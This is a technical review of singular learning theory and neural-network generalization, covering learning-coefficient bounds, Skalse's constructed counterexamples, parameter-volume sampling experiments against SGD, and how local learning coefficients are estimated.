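For deep ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper bound on λ. Their theorem confirms that the rate does not depend on the size of the learning network, but it leaves the constant unspecified, so nobody can evaluate the result for a real network.

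### A bound near a single solution

Wang and Yang's bound applies to random draws from a posterior, but SGD returns a single parameter setting. Muta and Imaizumi (November 2026) prove a bound for any setting close enough to a best one, however the learner found it. They assume that the model can represent the best possible predictor, that the loss is analytic, and that the gradients of the loss at the best settings vary across examples by no more than a constant times the curvature. Losses of the form −log p satisfy the third condition.

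Their bound uses covering numbers. Take all the settings within distance δ of a best setting w₀, and regard each as a function that assigns a loss to every example. The covering number N(τ) is the smallest number of such functions needed so that every other one is within τ of one of them. Fewer functions mean less room to fit noise. Muta and Imaizumi prove that

N(τ) ≤ (1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀)) for every τ > ρ, with ρ = Cδ²,

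where λ(w₀) is the local learning coefficient, and L and C are constants that depend on the model near w₀. The total number of parameters does not appear in the exponent.

The floor ρ exists because the proof ignores the flat directions. In directions where the loss has no curvature, moving a distance δ changes the loss on any example by at most about δ². At resolutions coarser than that, only the curved directions matter, and their number is the rank r of the matrix of second derivatives at w₀. The proof obtains r as the exponent and then replaces it with 2λ, which is at least r. This replacement can only weaken the bound, so the argument gains nothing from what singular learning theory adds to λ beyond the count of curved directions.

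The resulting bound on test loss, for every w within δ of w₀, is

test loss ≤ training loss + 96 √(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η,

with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), where B is the largest possible loss near w₀ and C is a new constant. More data do not reduce the term Cδ² unless training also ends closer to w₀. The square root makes the rate slower than the 1/n of the Bayesian theorems. If L = B, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until n is about 18,000 times λ. With 50,000 examples λ would have to be below 3, which is far smaller than any of the coefficients computed for networks of practical size.

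Muta and Imaizumi tested the rank inequality on small networks that compute the zero function, using sampling to obtain an estimate λ̂ of λ. With GELU, a smooth activation, 2λ̂ roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. With ReLU, which violates the analyticity assumption, the results did not clearly support the inequality.

### Guarantees and reasons

A bound below the error of guessing guarantees, under its assumptions, that a model predicts better than guessing. Neither of the 2026 bounds is that low at the sample sizes that make overparameterization puzzling, but tighter constants could change this. The direct estimate for matrix completion cut the required sample more than a thousandfold without new theory.

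Even a tight bound would not establish that a small λ is the reason a network generalizes. Muta and Imaizumi give the example of a linear network with three weight matrices. Suppose its layers have widths 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the true function is zero. The network computes zero if any one of its matrices is zero and the other two are simple projections. The local learning coefficient is 1 if the last matrix is zero, 1.5 if the middle one is, and 2.5 if the first one is. These three settings compute the same function, so they have the same test error, but the complexity term in the bound is about 60 per cent larger when the first matrix is zero than when the last one is. The bound has to cover every function near the chosen setting, and the number of nearby functions need not affect the test error of the one that training found.

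A small λ could still affect which solution a learner finds, since a Bayesian posterior favours regions of low λ. But a bound that holds for every setting in a neighbourhood can't test this claim about how learning selects among solutions.

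## Constructed counterexamples: singular models with a bad inductive bias

A Bayesian posterior favours solutions with a small learning coefficient λ. This helps to explain generalization only if those solutions also predict real data well. Levine gives the usual slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions, and defines "simpler" as having a smaller λ. Under that definition the slogan holds for a Bayesian learner in the large-sample limit, but Joar Skalse argued in November 2023 that the preferred solutions need not be simple in any other sense, and he built a model to show it.

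### Skalse's argument

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* sets out the argument in four steps:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, one must understand its inductive bias, meaning its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior over parameters and on its parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting to the function the learner then computes.
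3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. So the theory cannot explain generalization.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to step 3 because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to functions. He is right about the map. A linear network with ten weight matrices has a lower λ than one with a single matrix, although both can compute the same functions. The prior matters much less, as long as the parameter space is compact.

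A weaker version of step 3 still holds. Watanabe's λ/n law applies to any map, so we cannot use it alone to identify which maps give a small λ to the functions that occur in the world. Skalse calls the guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because the learner generalizes well only relative to its own implicit prior. That is slightly too strong, since the law holds for each true function separately, but the map determines which true functions have a small λ.

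### The polynomial learner

Skalse's example has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant is intuitively the best guess. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged there. If θ₁ = 1 and the other fourteen parameters are zero, one can change any one of those fourteen without changing the function. (In the first version of the post the factors ran the other way, which favoured the constant. Skalse reversed them after a reader pointed this out.)

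Calculating λ gives a different result. Take each of the five functions in turn as the truth, with x drawn from a continuous distribution. K is then within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Since no two coefficients share a parameter, their contributions to λ add up, and so do their contributions to m − 1. Each coefficient is a chain of single weights like the one in the section on computed coefficients, so it contributes 1/2 to λ whatever its true value. If that value is zero, a chain of k weights also adds k − 1 to m − 1. The totals are:

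| True function | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |

So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express, the same as for an ordinary quartic with five coefficients. If x is instead fixed at 1, its value in the single training point, the loss is half the squared difference between the sum of the coefficients and 1. λ is then again constant, with a value of 1/2 at all five solutions.

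As Skalse says, the learner prefers x⁴, but this preference comes from the multiplicity and the bounded term of the free energy. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on every parameter and n = 50,000 examples, about 8,600 times more prior volume lies near ½x⁴ than near ½, a preference of about 9 nats. Here "near" means that every coefficient is within 1/√n of its target. If the true function is the constant ½, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the noise has unit variance, the data outweigh the preference after about 75 examples.

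Skalse adds that the same thing would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. If the pattern of factors continues, a polynomial of degree 999 has 500,500 parameters, and its constant term is a product of 1,000 of them. A product of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 is almost always tiny, so the prior density at ½ is about e^(−6,270). A learner that predicts zero instead of ½ loses only 0.125 nats per example, so it would need about 50,000 examples, all of Skalse's dataset, to learn the constant. Just before that point, its error would be about twelve times λ/n, since λ is 500 for every true function.

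This supports Skalse's conclusion about the learner better than his own explanation does, because the learner has a terrible inductive bias that λ does not reflect. The result also depends heavily on the prior, although λ is 500 under both priors. If each parameter ranges from −2 to 2, the same constant comes to about 63 nats, and the learner needs only about 500 examples. At these sample sizes, the theory's leading term leaves out most of what determines how well the learner predicts.

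### Models in which λ favours the wrong function

It is easy to build a model where λ itself points the wrong way. Let

f(x) = (1 + θ³)x⁴,

with θ between −2 and 2. The model computes x⁴ at θ = 0, where K is proportional to θ⁶ and λ is 1/6. It computes the zero function at θ = −1, where 1 + θ³ is close to 3(θ + 1), so K is quadratic and λ is 1/2. With x spread evenly from −1 to 1 and 50,000 examples, about 13 per cent of a uniform prior fits x⁴ nearly perfectly (K ≤ 1/n), compared with 0.3 per cent for the zero function. The more complicated function has the lower λ and by far the larger volume.

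*The Local Learning Coefficient* includes a more extreme example, partly in reply to Skalse. Its model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 for the identity and 1/16 for the table. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 2, then at 50,000 examples half the mass of a uniform prior fits the table nearly perfectly, and less than 0.1% fits the identity that well.

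Neither model contradicts the λ/n law. The Bayes error is 1/(2n) if the truth is the identity and 1/(16n) if it is the table. Both errors are small because the models have only one parameter. Even a learner that strongly favours the table at first would switch to the identity after a few examples, since the table does not fit them. A bad bias causes lasting errors only when many bad functions fit all the training data, which happens in large networks but cannot happen in one-parameter models.

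### Learning coefficient and program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal computer. Skalse uses it as a rough stand-in for simplicity, though he says the idea he has in mind is more intuitive. Murfet replied in the comments that λ measures something else. Kolmogorov complexity is the number of bits needed to write down a program, whereas λ measures the bits needed to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. By the volume law, halving the tolerated error K takes about λ more bits. In the lookup-table model, this is half a bit for the identity and a sixteenth of a bit for the table.

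Specifying the model still requires specifying the table. Troiani and Murfet's bound on the Solomonoff code length includes the table's complexity in the additive constant, not in λ log n. If the table holds 1,000 random bits, the constant has to include about 690 nats for them, while λ log n is only 0.7 nats at 50,000 examples. λ therefore doesn't measure any complexity that the designer has put into the model in advance.

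One commenter on Skalse's post used a similar argument to limit how bad a simple map can be. A function can be described by specifying the map and then the region of parameter space where the map produces that function. This description is short if the map is simple and the region is large, so a complex function can occupy a large share of parameter space only if the map is complex. But the argument puts no lower limit on the share that a simple function gets. The polynomial learner has a short description, yet it gives almost no prior density to the constant ½. The commenter concluded that we need to explain why neural networks give a negligible share to so few of the useful simple functions.

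λ can differ from program length even when the parameters are themselves programs. In *Simple versus Short*, a post from March 2024, Murfet considers a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that runs any program given to it as a string of symbols. He lets the machine misread a symbol of the program with a small probability h. Suppose the program still gives the right answer after up to k misreadings of that symbol. A wrong answer then needs at least k + 1 misreadings, so the output distribution changes by an amount of order h^(k+1), and K is of order h^(2k+2). The symbol adds at most 1/(2k+2) to λ, which is 1/2 if the program has no protection against misreading and 1/4 if it can survive one error.

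So two programs of equal length and accuracy can have different values of λ, and the posterior will put more weight on the one that corrects errors. A programmer can add error correction by running a program several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it slower and no shorter. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) also notes that a wrong program that fits well on average and has a small λ may dominate the posterior until n is large.

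λ is still a description length in one sense. In a regular model, n examples justify writing down each of the d parameters to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes (d/2) log n nats in total. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends this minimum description length principle to singular models and finds that the leading contribution to a model's compressibility comes from degeneracy, not curvature. λ log n measures the length of the parameters given the architecture, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the distribution of inputs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory through an upper bound on the error of Bayesian networks, which also covers test inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

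### Where Skalse and the theory's advocates agree

Skalse and Murfet largely agreed on the mathematics. Murfet accepted that one can set up a learner in which λ is large for the zero function and small for x². He also conceded most of question (ii), which is about neural networks in particular. He said he had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed the theory had settled that question, and he thought Skalse's criticism of how advocates presented the theory was fair. At the time, he thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding phase transitions, the abrupt changes in what a network has learned.

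Skalse agreed that expressing prediction error in terms of λ and the singular fluctuation ν was relevant and nontrivial. But he expected to learn more from studying the parameter-function map directly, because he thinks simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones do. If one assumes this and that low λ goes with simplicity, he argues, singular learning theory is no longer needed to explain generalization.

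Liam Carroll thought the polynomial example was pathological and that λ probably correlates with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. He cited a small ReLU network in which the posterior gave more probability to a solution using one hidden unit than to one using two. Skalse agreed that the example was "definitely pathological" and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that the theorems do not imply this, so any explanation has to assume it.

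One model with a low λ for a complicated function is enough to refute the inference from low λ to simplicity for singular models in general. This breaks the step in Hoogland's chain from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. It does not refute the inference for neural networks, which have a particular kind of map from parameters to functions. That would require a network of a standard architecture in which complicated functions systematically have lower λ than simple ones, and none of the examples here is such a network.

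Another commenter gave a reason to think neural networks are different. The commenter said that every point in the polynomial learner has the same symmetries, such as changing θ₂ and θ₃ while keeping their product fixed. (This is not quite true, because the curve of constant product becomes two crossing lines when the product is zero, but the crossing changes only m.) A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them vanishes, and the hidden unit that made it can move its breakpoint along the line without changing the function. Functions with fewer kinks therefore leave more freedom to change the parameters in this way. Skalse replied that this was probably true of neural networks but depended on how the functions are parameterized.

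The computed coefficients agree with the kink argument. For ReLU and tanh networks, the upper bounds on λ grow with the size of the smaller network that generates the data, so functions that a small network can compute have low bounds. Because these are only upper bounds, a function that needs a large network could still have a low λ. Being computable by a small network is also a different kind of simplicity from being computable by a short program. A short program can repeat one operation many times, while a feedforward network may need separate units for each repetition.

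Even if we could prove that low λ means simplicity in networks, explaining generalization would still require an assumption about the world. Skalse assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions, and says that mathematics cannot establish this. When another commenter argued that a wide network has a low λ if a narrower network generated the data, Skalse asked whether the commenter was just assuming that the networks' bias matches our expectations about the world. The commenter answered that they were assuming only that small networks describe the world well, which is a claim we have to test on data.

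*The Local Learning Coefficient* accepts Skalse's central point that a bias towards low λ cannot on its own explain the simplicity bias of networks, since a different model would have different biases. It calls its own lookup-table model contrived. The weights of a real network seem more like source code than like a parameter that mixes two predefined functions. The paper therefore raises the possibility that, for neural networks and perhaps some broader class of models, λ measures a complexity that does not depend on the choice of model. This remains a conjecture, and the counterexamples show that any proof would have to use specific properties of neural networks.

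## Sampling experiments: is it singularities or volume in parameter space?

Skalse's own explanation of generalization is that the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions and that SGD finds functions with probability roughly proportional to the volume of parameter space they occupy. Much of the evidence comes from the group of Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and Skalse co-wrote one of the group's main papers. In *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) treats the two claims as separate hypotheses, because the map could favour simple functions even if SGD did not find functions in proportion to their volume.

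### How often random networks compute simple functions

The basic experiment is to draw a network's parameters at random, record the function it computes, and repeat. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The network has 2,001 parameters. Its 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and it can express almost all of them.

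A few functions came up repeatedly in the 10 billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The probability of the function ranked r-th by frequency closely followed 1/(88.7 r), which gives the most common function about 1 per cent of all draws. Extended to every function, this formula makes the rarest about 10^39 times less likely than the most common, although 10 billion draws can check it only for the most common functions. Every common function was simple by several measures, including how far a compression algorithm can shorten its list of 128 outputs.

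Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory. If a map is itself simple to describe, the probability of an output f under random inputs satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend only on the map. The bound caps the share of complicated functions but guarantees nothing to simple ones, and a uniform distribution would also satisfy it. The bias of neural networks is therefore an experimental finding, and it has exceptions. Louis notes that it fades in deep networks with tanh units when the random weights have a large variance, a regime that physicists call chaotic.

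Valle Pérez and colleagues then turned the bias into a bound on test error. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all n training examples correctly. For a learner that picks at random among the networks that do so, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−log(1 − error) ≤ [−log P(S) + log(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

They estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process, the probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network had a test error of 2.3 per cent on MNIST, and the bound was 13.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error was 32.0 per cent and the bound 48.5 per cent. The bound for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 was 51.8 per cent, slightly above the error rate of random guessing.

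These bounds are informative at 10,000 examples, whereas the explicit bound that Wang and Yang derived through λ needed billions. This is because the Gaussian process estimates the penalty, −log P(S), directly instead of splitting it into λ log n and an unknown constant. This penalty is the free energy of a learner that rejects every parameter setting with a training mistake. The MNIST bound implies a free energy of about 1,430 nats, compared with 6,931 for random guessing. A λ of 155 with no constant would give this value, but so would a λ of 50 with a constant of 970 nats.

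### Whether gradient descent follows the volume

The bound assumes that SGD picks at random among the networks that fit. This would be roughly true if the noise in the gradients were constant and equally strong in every direction, because SGD would then behave like a standard method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior (*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). Real gradient noise may not meet that condition, so the assumption needs to be tested experimentally.

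In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times on the same 10,000 MNIST images, labelled even or odd. They recorded how each trained network classified 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as one function. They also drew a million functions from the Gaussian-process posterior. Of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns, 913 appeared in both samples, and these made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. On a small radar dataset with 301 training examples, an SGD variant had the lower error, at 4.59 per cent compared with 5.41 per cent for the posterior.

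The agreement is impressive but less detailed than the number of possible patterns suggests. An average network made about two mistakes on the 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of each pattern therefore follows roughly from how often each image is misclassified, so much of the match could come from SGD-trained networks and networks sampled from the posterior tending to misclassify the same few images. The posterior is also that of an infinitely wide network.

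A more direct method, called guess and check, is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. It is feasible only for tiny datasets. At a free energy of 1,430 nats, for example, about one random network in 10^621 would fit the 10,000 MNIST images. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by guessing generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions take up much more of weight space than bad ones.

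Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to poorly chosen starting weights for SGD. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD reached 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing reached 82.8. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right, and training stalls before the network has separated the classes by a wide margin. Guessing is unaffected because rescaling a ReLU network's weights does not change its classifications. Running SGD from networks found by guessing improved almost all of them.

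Making the networks wider raised the accuracy of SGD but left the accuracy of guessing and the share of random networks that fit the data about the same. Adding depth made both methods less accurate, though it sometimes left SGD unchanged. So at these sample sizes, the benefit of extra width comes from SGD, not from volume or λ.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. For linear, tanh and other odd activations, as the width grows, guessing does no better on unmeasured directions than a random network that ignores the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the matrix in two-layer linear networks. Greater depth helps guessing in linear networks with a rank-one target, where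 the chance that a guessed solution fails to generalize shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. Experiments on 5×5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with the width and depth results.

Most of the contrary evidence uses very little data, and SGD's advantage may depend on that. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing. It used a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. This made it possible to estimate how many weight settings fit every training image, and how those settings score on test images, even where random guessing would never find one. Across three architectures and two datasets, gradient training's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training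 set grew.

Pakman and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on larger datasets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the largest volume of well-fitting weights generalized at least as well as highly tuned SGD, though in one example this no longer held once the network was wide enough. The two sets of results suggest that SGD matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. But the largest training set in Pakman and colleagues' experiments had only 600 images.

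A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* thought people underestimate the difference between SGD and posterior sampling. Networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize instead of generalizing, and the commenter argued that posterior sampling cannot explain this. Skalse replied that memorizing solutions have some posterior weight, so they should sometimes appear, and asked whether they appear much more often than predicted.

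Evidence that SGD departs from random sampling counts against both explanations, because λ also describes a Bayesian learner.

### Why random networks that fit the data can generalize

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guessing works when a narrow "teacher" network generated the labels. Let p be the probability that a random network computes exactly the teacher's function. Guessing takes at most about 1/p draws, and each draw is independent of the training data. The learner is therefore in effect choosing among 1/p functions fixed in advance, and a classical argument gives the number of examples needed for an error below ε, with probability 1 − δ:

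n ≥ [−log p + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε.

Suppose every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student can copy the teacher by matching each of the teacher's hidden units with one of its own and setting the outgoing weights of the remaining units to zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any value. For 784 inputs, 600 hidden units, one output, no biases and a teacher with 20 hidden units, this fixes 16,280 of the 471,000 weights, so −log p is at most 16,280 log Q.

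Singular learning theory gives the same count when one bounds λ by holding the surplus outgoing weights near zero. Each of these weights contributes log Q in Buzaglo and colleagues' result and ½ log n in singular learning theory.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved a result with a third price. They assume that the labels are exact real numbers without noise, that the network depends analytically on its weights and inputs, and that some parameter setting reproduces the truth. Then a random parameter setting that fits the data exactly has zero error on all new data, with probability one, once n reaches

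d − (dimension of the set of true parameters) + 1.

Each constrained weight costs one example, because each exact real-valued label gives one equation. For the network above, with tanh units, the three results compare as follows:

| Result | Cost per constrained weight | Total for 16,280 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues, Q = 256 | log 256, or 5.5 nats | about 90,000 nats |
| Singular learning theory, leading term at n = 50,000 | ½ log n, or 5.4 nats | about 88,000 nats |
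| Yoshida and colleagues, exact labels | one example | 16,281 examples |

With 256 levels per weight, Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem needs about 900,000 examples to guarantee an error below 10 per cent, whereas a bound that counts all 471,000 weights would need 26 million. With only three levels, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 36 per cent from 50,000 examples. The theorem explains why the student's size matters so little, but it does not guarantee a small error for a network like this trained on 50,000 images. All three results also assume a small true network.

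### One formula for both accounts

If one keeps the constant c of the volume law, v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), the penalty for learning a function from n examples is

−log v(1/n) ≈ λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c.

The volume account uses the whole right-hand side, while an explanation based on λ alone keeps only the first term, which dominates in the limit. How closely the two explanations agree depends on c, which λ does not determine and which changes with the prior.

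In several of the experiments above, c accounts for the entire penalty. When a network outputs only yes or no and each training label is wrong with some fixed probability, the network's divergence from the truth, K(w), depends only on how often it disagrees with the true function. Over a finite set of inputs, K(w) therefore takes only finitely many values. Once ε is smaller than the lowest positive value, the only parameter settings with K(w) below ε are those that compute the true function. Their volume stops shrinking as ε decreases, so λ = 0 for every function that occupies positive volume, and c is P(f). The same is true of networks whose weights can be only +1 or −1. λ is therefore the same for all the functions in the Boolean experiments, although their probabilities appear to differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

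When outputs are smooth, both terms matter, and they can favor different solutions. Suppose solution A has λ = 100 and solution B has λ = 110, but c is larger for B by a factor of e^150. At 50,000 examples, B's volume is larger by a factor of about e^42. A's volume becomes larger only above about 3.3 million examples, so ranking the solutions by λ gives the wrong order of volume below that point.

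The matrix experiments of Alexander and colleagues show where λ helps and where it stops helping. For a product of two 5×5 matrices, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 10.5 when the true matrix has rank one and 12.5 when it has full rank. Widening the inner layer to eight raises the rank-one value to 12.5 and removes the preference, which fits the failure of guessing in wide networks. Adding matrices lowers it to 9.5 at a depth of four, which fits the benefit of depth. But λ then stays at 9.5 however deep the network gets, while the theorem shows that the chance of failure keeps falling towards zero for any fixed limit on the training loss. That further improvement must come from the multiplicity and c. (The theorem also rescales the product to unit size, which lowers both values of λ by ½ and leaves the gap unchanged.)

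### What the algebraic geometry adds

A common objection to singular learning theory is that its basic idea is much older than its recent use in deep learning. In the 1990s Hinton and van Camp, and later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, connected good generalization with flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In 2017 *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* showed that posterior sampling favours minima with large Bayesian evidence, the prior-weighted volume around a minimum, and neither this result nor the earlier work needed the resolution of singularities.

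Counting grid points can also reproduce the preference for singular points that the theory predicts. If one rounds the weights a and b in the model abx to a grid, and also rounds the function it computes, then the zero function comes from more grid points near the origin than near any other point on the axes. Singular learning theory adds a precise account of what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine and the dataset infinitely large. Buzaglo and colleagues' proof for weights with few levels, and the results for weights of ±1, are evidence that this limit is not essential to generalization, since if it were, networks with very coarse weights should generalize badly.

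The theory's advocates can answer that λ, unlike cruder measures such as flatness, does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, so it cannot change the exponent λ. In the model abx with true slope 1, the loss (ab − 1)² has a second derivative in the b direction of 2 at a = b = 1 and 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, though the function is the same at both points and λ is ½ at both.

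For the same reason, λ does not capture some differences that affect how much data a learner needs. Doubling the width of the prior reduced the data needed by the degree-999 version of Skalse's polynomial learner by a factor of about 100, without changing λ.

λ also carries more information than a count of flat directions. The loss w⁴ has a single best setting, so the set of true parameters has dimension zero and a dimension count gives one effective parameter. Its second derivative at zero vanishes, so a count of curved directions gives none. The theory gives 2λ = ½, which correctly predicts how the Bayes error falls when the data are noisy. When there is no noise and the learner fits the data exactly, the dimension count is the relevant one, as in Yoshida and colleagues' theorem.

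The most practical advantage of λ is that one can estimate it near a single trained solution. Measuring the total volume of all the good solutions of a large network is far harder. But a local estimate of λ, like a local measurement of volume, can mislead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis allows for flatter minima that training never finds, since many individually small minima can add up to a large volume.

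### A test on which the accounts disagree

The clearest difference is in how the odds between two solutions change as more data arrive that do not distinguish them. Suppose a network can classify the training images by shape or by colour, and the two rules agree on every image in the training distribution. If the posterior depends only on the probability P(f) of each classifier under random weights, the odds between the two rules stay at P(f₁)/P(f₂) however many examples arrive.

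Singular learning theory predicts that if two solutions have the same loss and the same multiplicity, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ grow as n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2, ten times more data would make the odds 100 times higher. One could check this by sampling the posterior of a small network with smooth outputs at several values of n, estimating λ near each solution, and comparing the change in the odds with the prediction. Networks with ±1 weights, such as those in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, cannot be used for this test because λ is zero for every function they compute. One would have to measure separately whether SGD follows the same odds.

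Another test, already partly done, is to change the prior. Within any bounded region of weights, each function has the same λ under two normal priors with different variances, so an account based on λ alone predicts the same preferences under both when n is large. Pakman and colleagues report that in 2025 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, moving networks towards the chaotic regime weakened the bias towards simple functions and harmed generalization. This favours the volume account at the sample sizes people use. If the gap between the two priors closed as n grew, that would support the role of λ, since log c stays fixed while λ log n increases.

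## Measured learning coefficients and the test error of trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ for a network trained on photographs or text, because the true distribution is unknown. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the solution that training reached, and have compared these estimates with test accuracy and with how far a network can be compressed.

### How the estimate works

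The estimate, λ̂, comes from a random walk that starts at the trained parameters w*. The walk samples the posterior at inverse temperature β = 1/log n, and a penalty of ½γ times the squared distance from w* keeps it nearby. On average, the loss along such a walk is about λ/(nβ) above its minimum, so the estimate multiplies the rise by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average training loss along the walk − training loss at w*).

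The usual walk, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes SGD steps on small batches of examples and adds random noise to each step. Furman and Lau note that with small batches, the sampling is no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased. The result also depends on β, γ, the step size and the length of the walk, because these settings determine how far the walk goes and which directions it can explore.

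The effect of γ is easy to work out. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a walk that has run long enough adds

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ))

to λ̂. The direction counts in full, as ½, only if h is well above γ/(nβ), and it counts at half weight when the two are equal. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* kept nβ = 30 but set γ = 300 for language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used nβ = 1.77 and adjusted the other settings by hand to the size of the component it measured. The table adds two experiments from *The Local Learning Coefficient*, taking β = 1/log n.

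| Network | nβ | γ | Curvature that counts at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 4,621 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 5,453 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Small regression transformers | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Language models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Full model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

A direction with curvature 1 contributes almost its full weight to λ̂ in the small transformers but less than a tenth of it in the language models, so values of λ̂ from different studies are not comparable.

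The estimate λ̂ also depends on the length of the walk. In the ResNet18 experiments, most walks took about 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. These walks settle only in directions with curvature above about 0.4. In flatter directions they are still spreading when they stop, and each such direction adds an amount to λ̂ proportional to its curvature. If most directions are that flat, λ̂ behaves much like the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), a standard measure of sharpness.

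Estimator settings that work for one network can fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reused settings from a different network and got λ̂ = 157 ± 57 for a whole small model, while settings suited to one block of the model gave 147 ± 2 for that block. The estimate for one inactive unit was negative.

A negative λ̂ can also mean that w* is not a local minimum, as often happens midway through training. The walk then drifts downhill, and λ̂ no longer estimates a learning coefficient. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, avoided using the loss at w* as a reference by measuring how much the loss varies along the walk. In five small networks training on MNIST, this variance fell between epochs 40 and 100, but minibatch noise made up 77.5 per cent of it at epoch 40. With that noise subtracted, the variance reached a low point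 in mid-training and then rose in all five networks.

### Checks against exact values

The best evidence that λ̂ measures λ comes from deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. Lau and colleagues tested 545 random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The estimates were close to the exact values across this range, both at a true parameter setting and at a solution found by SGD. Step size and walk length had to be tuned separately for each size class, but the recommended diagnostic detects numerical error in the steps without needing the exact value.

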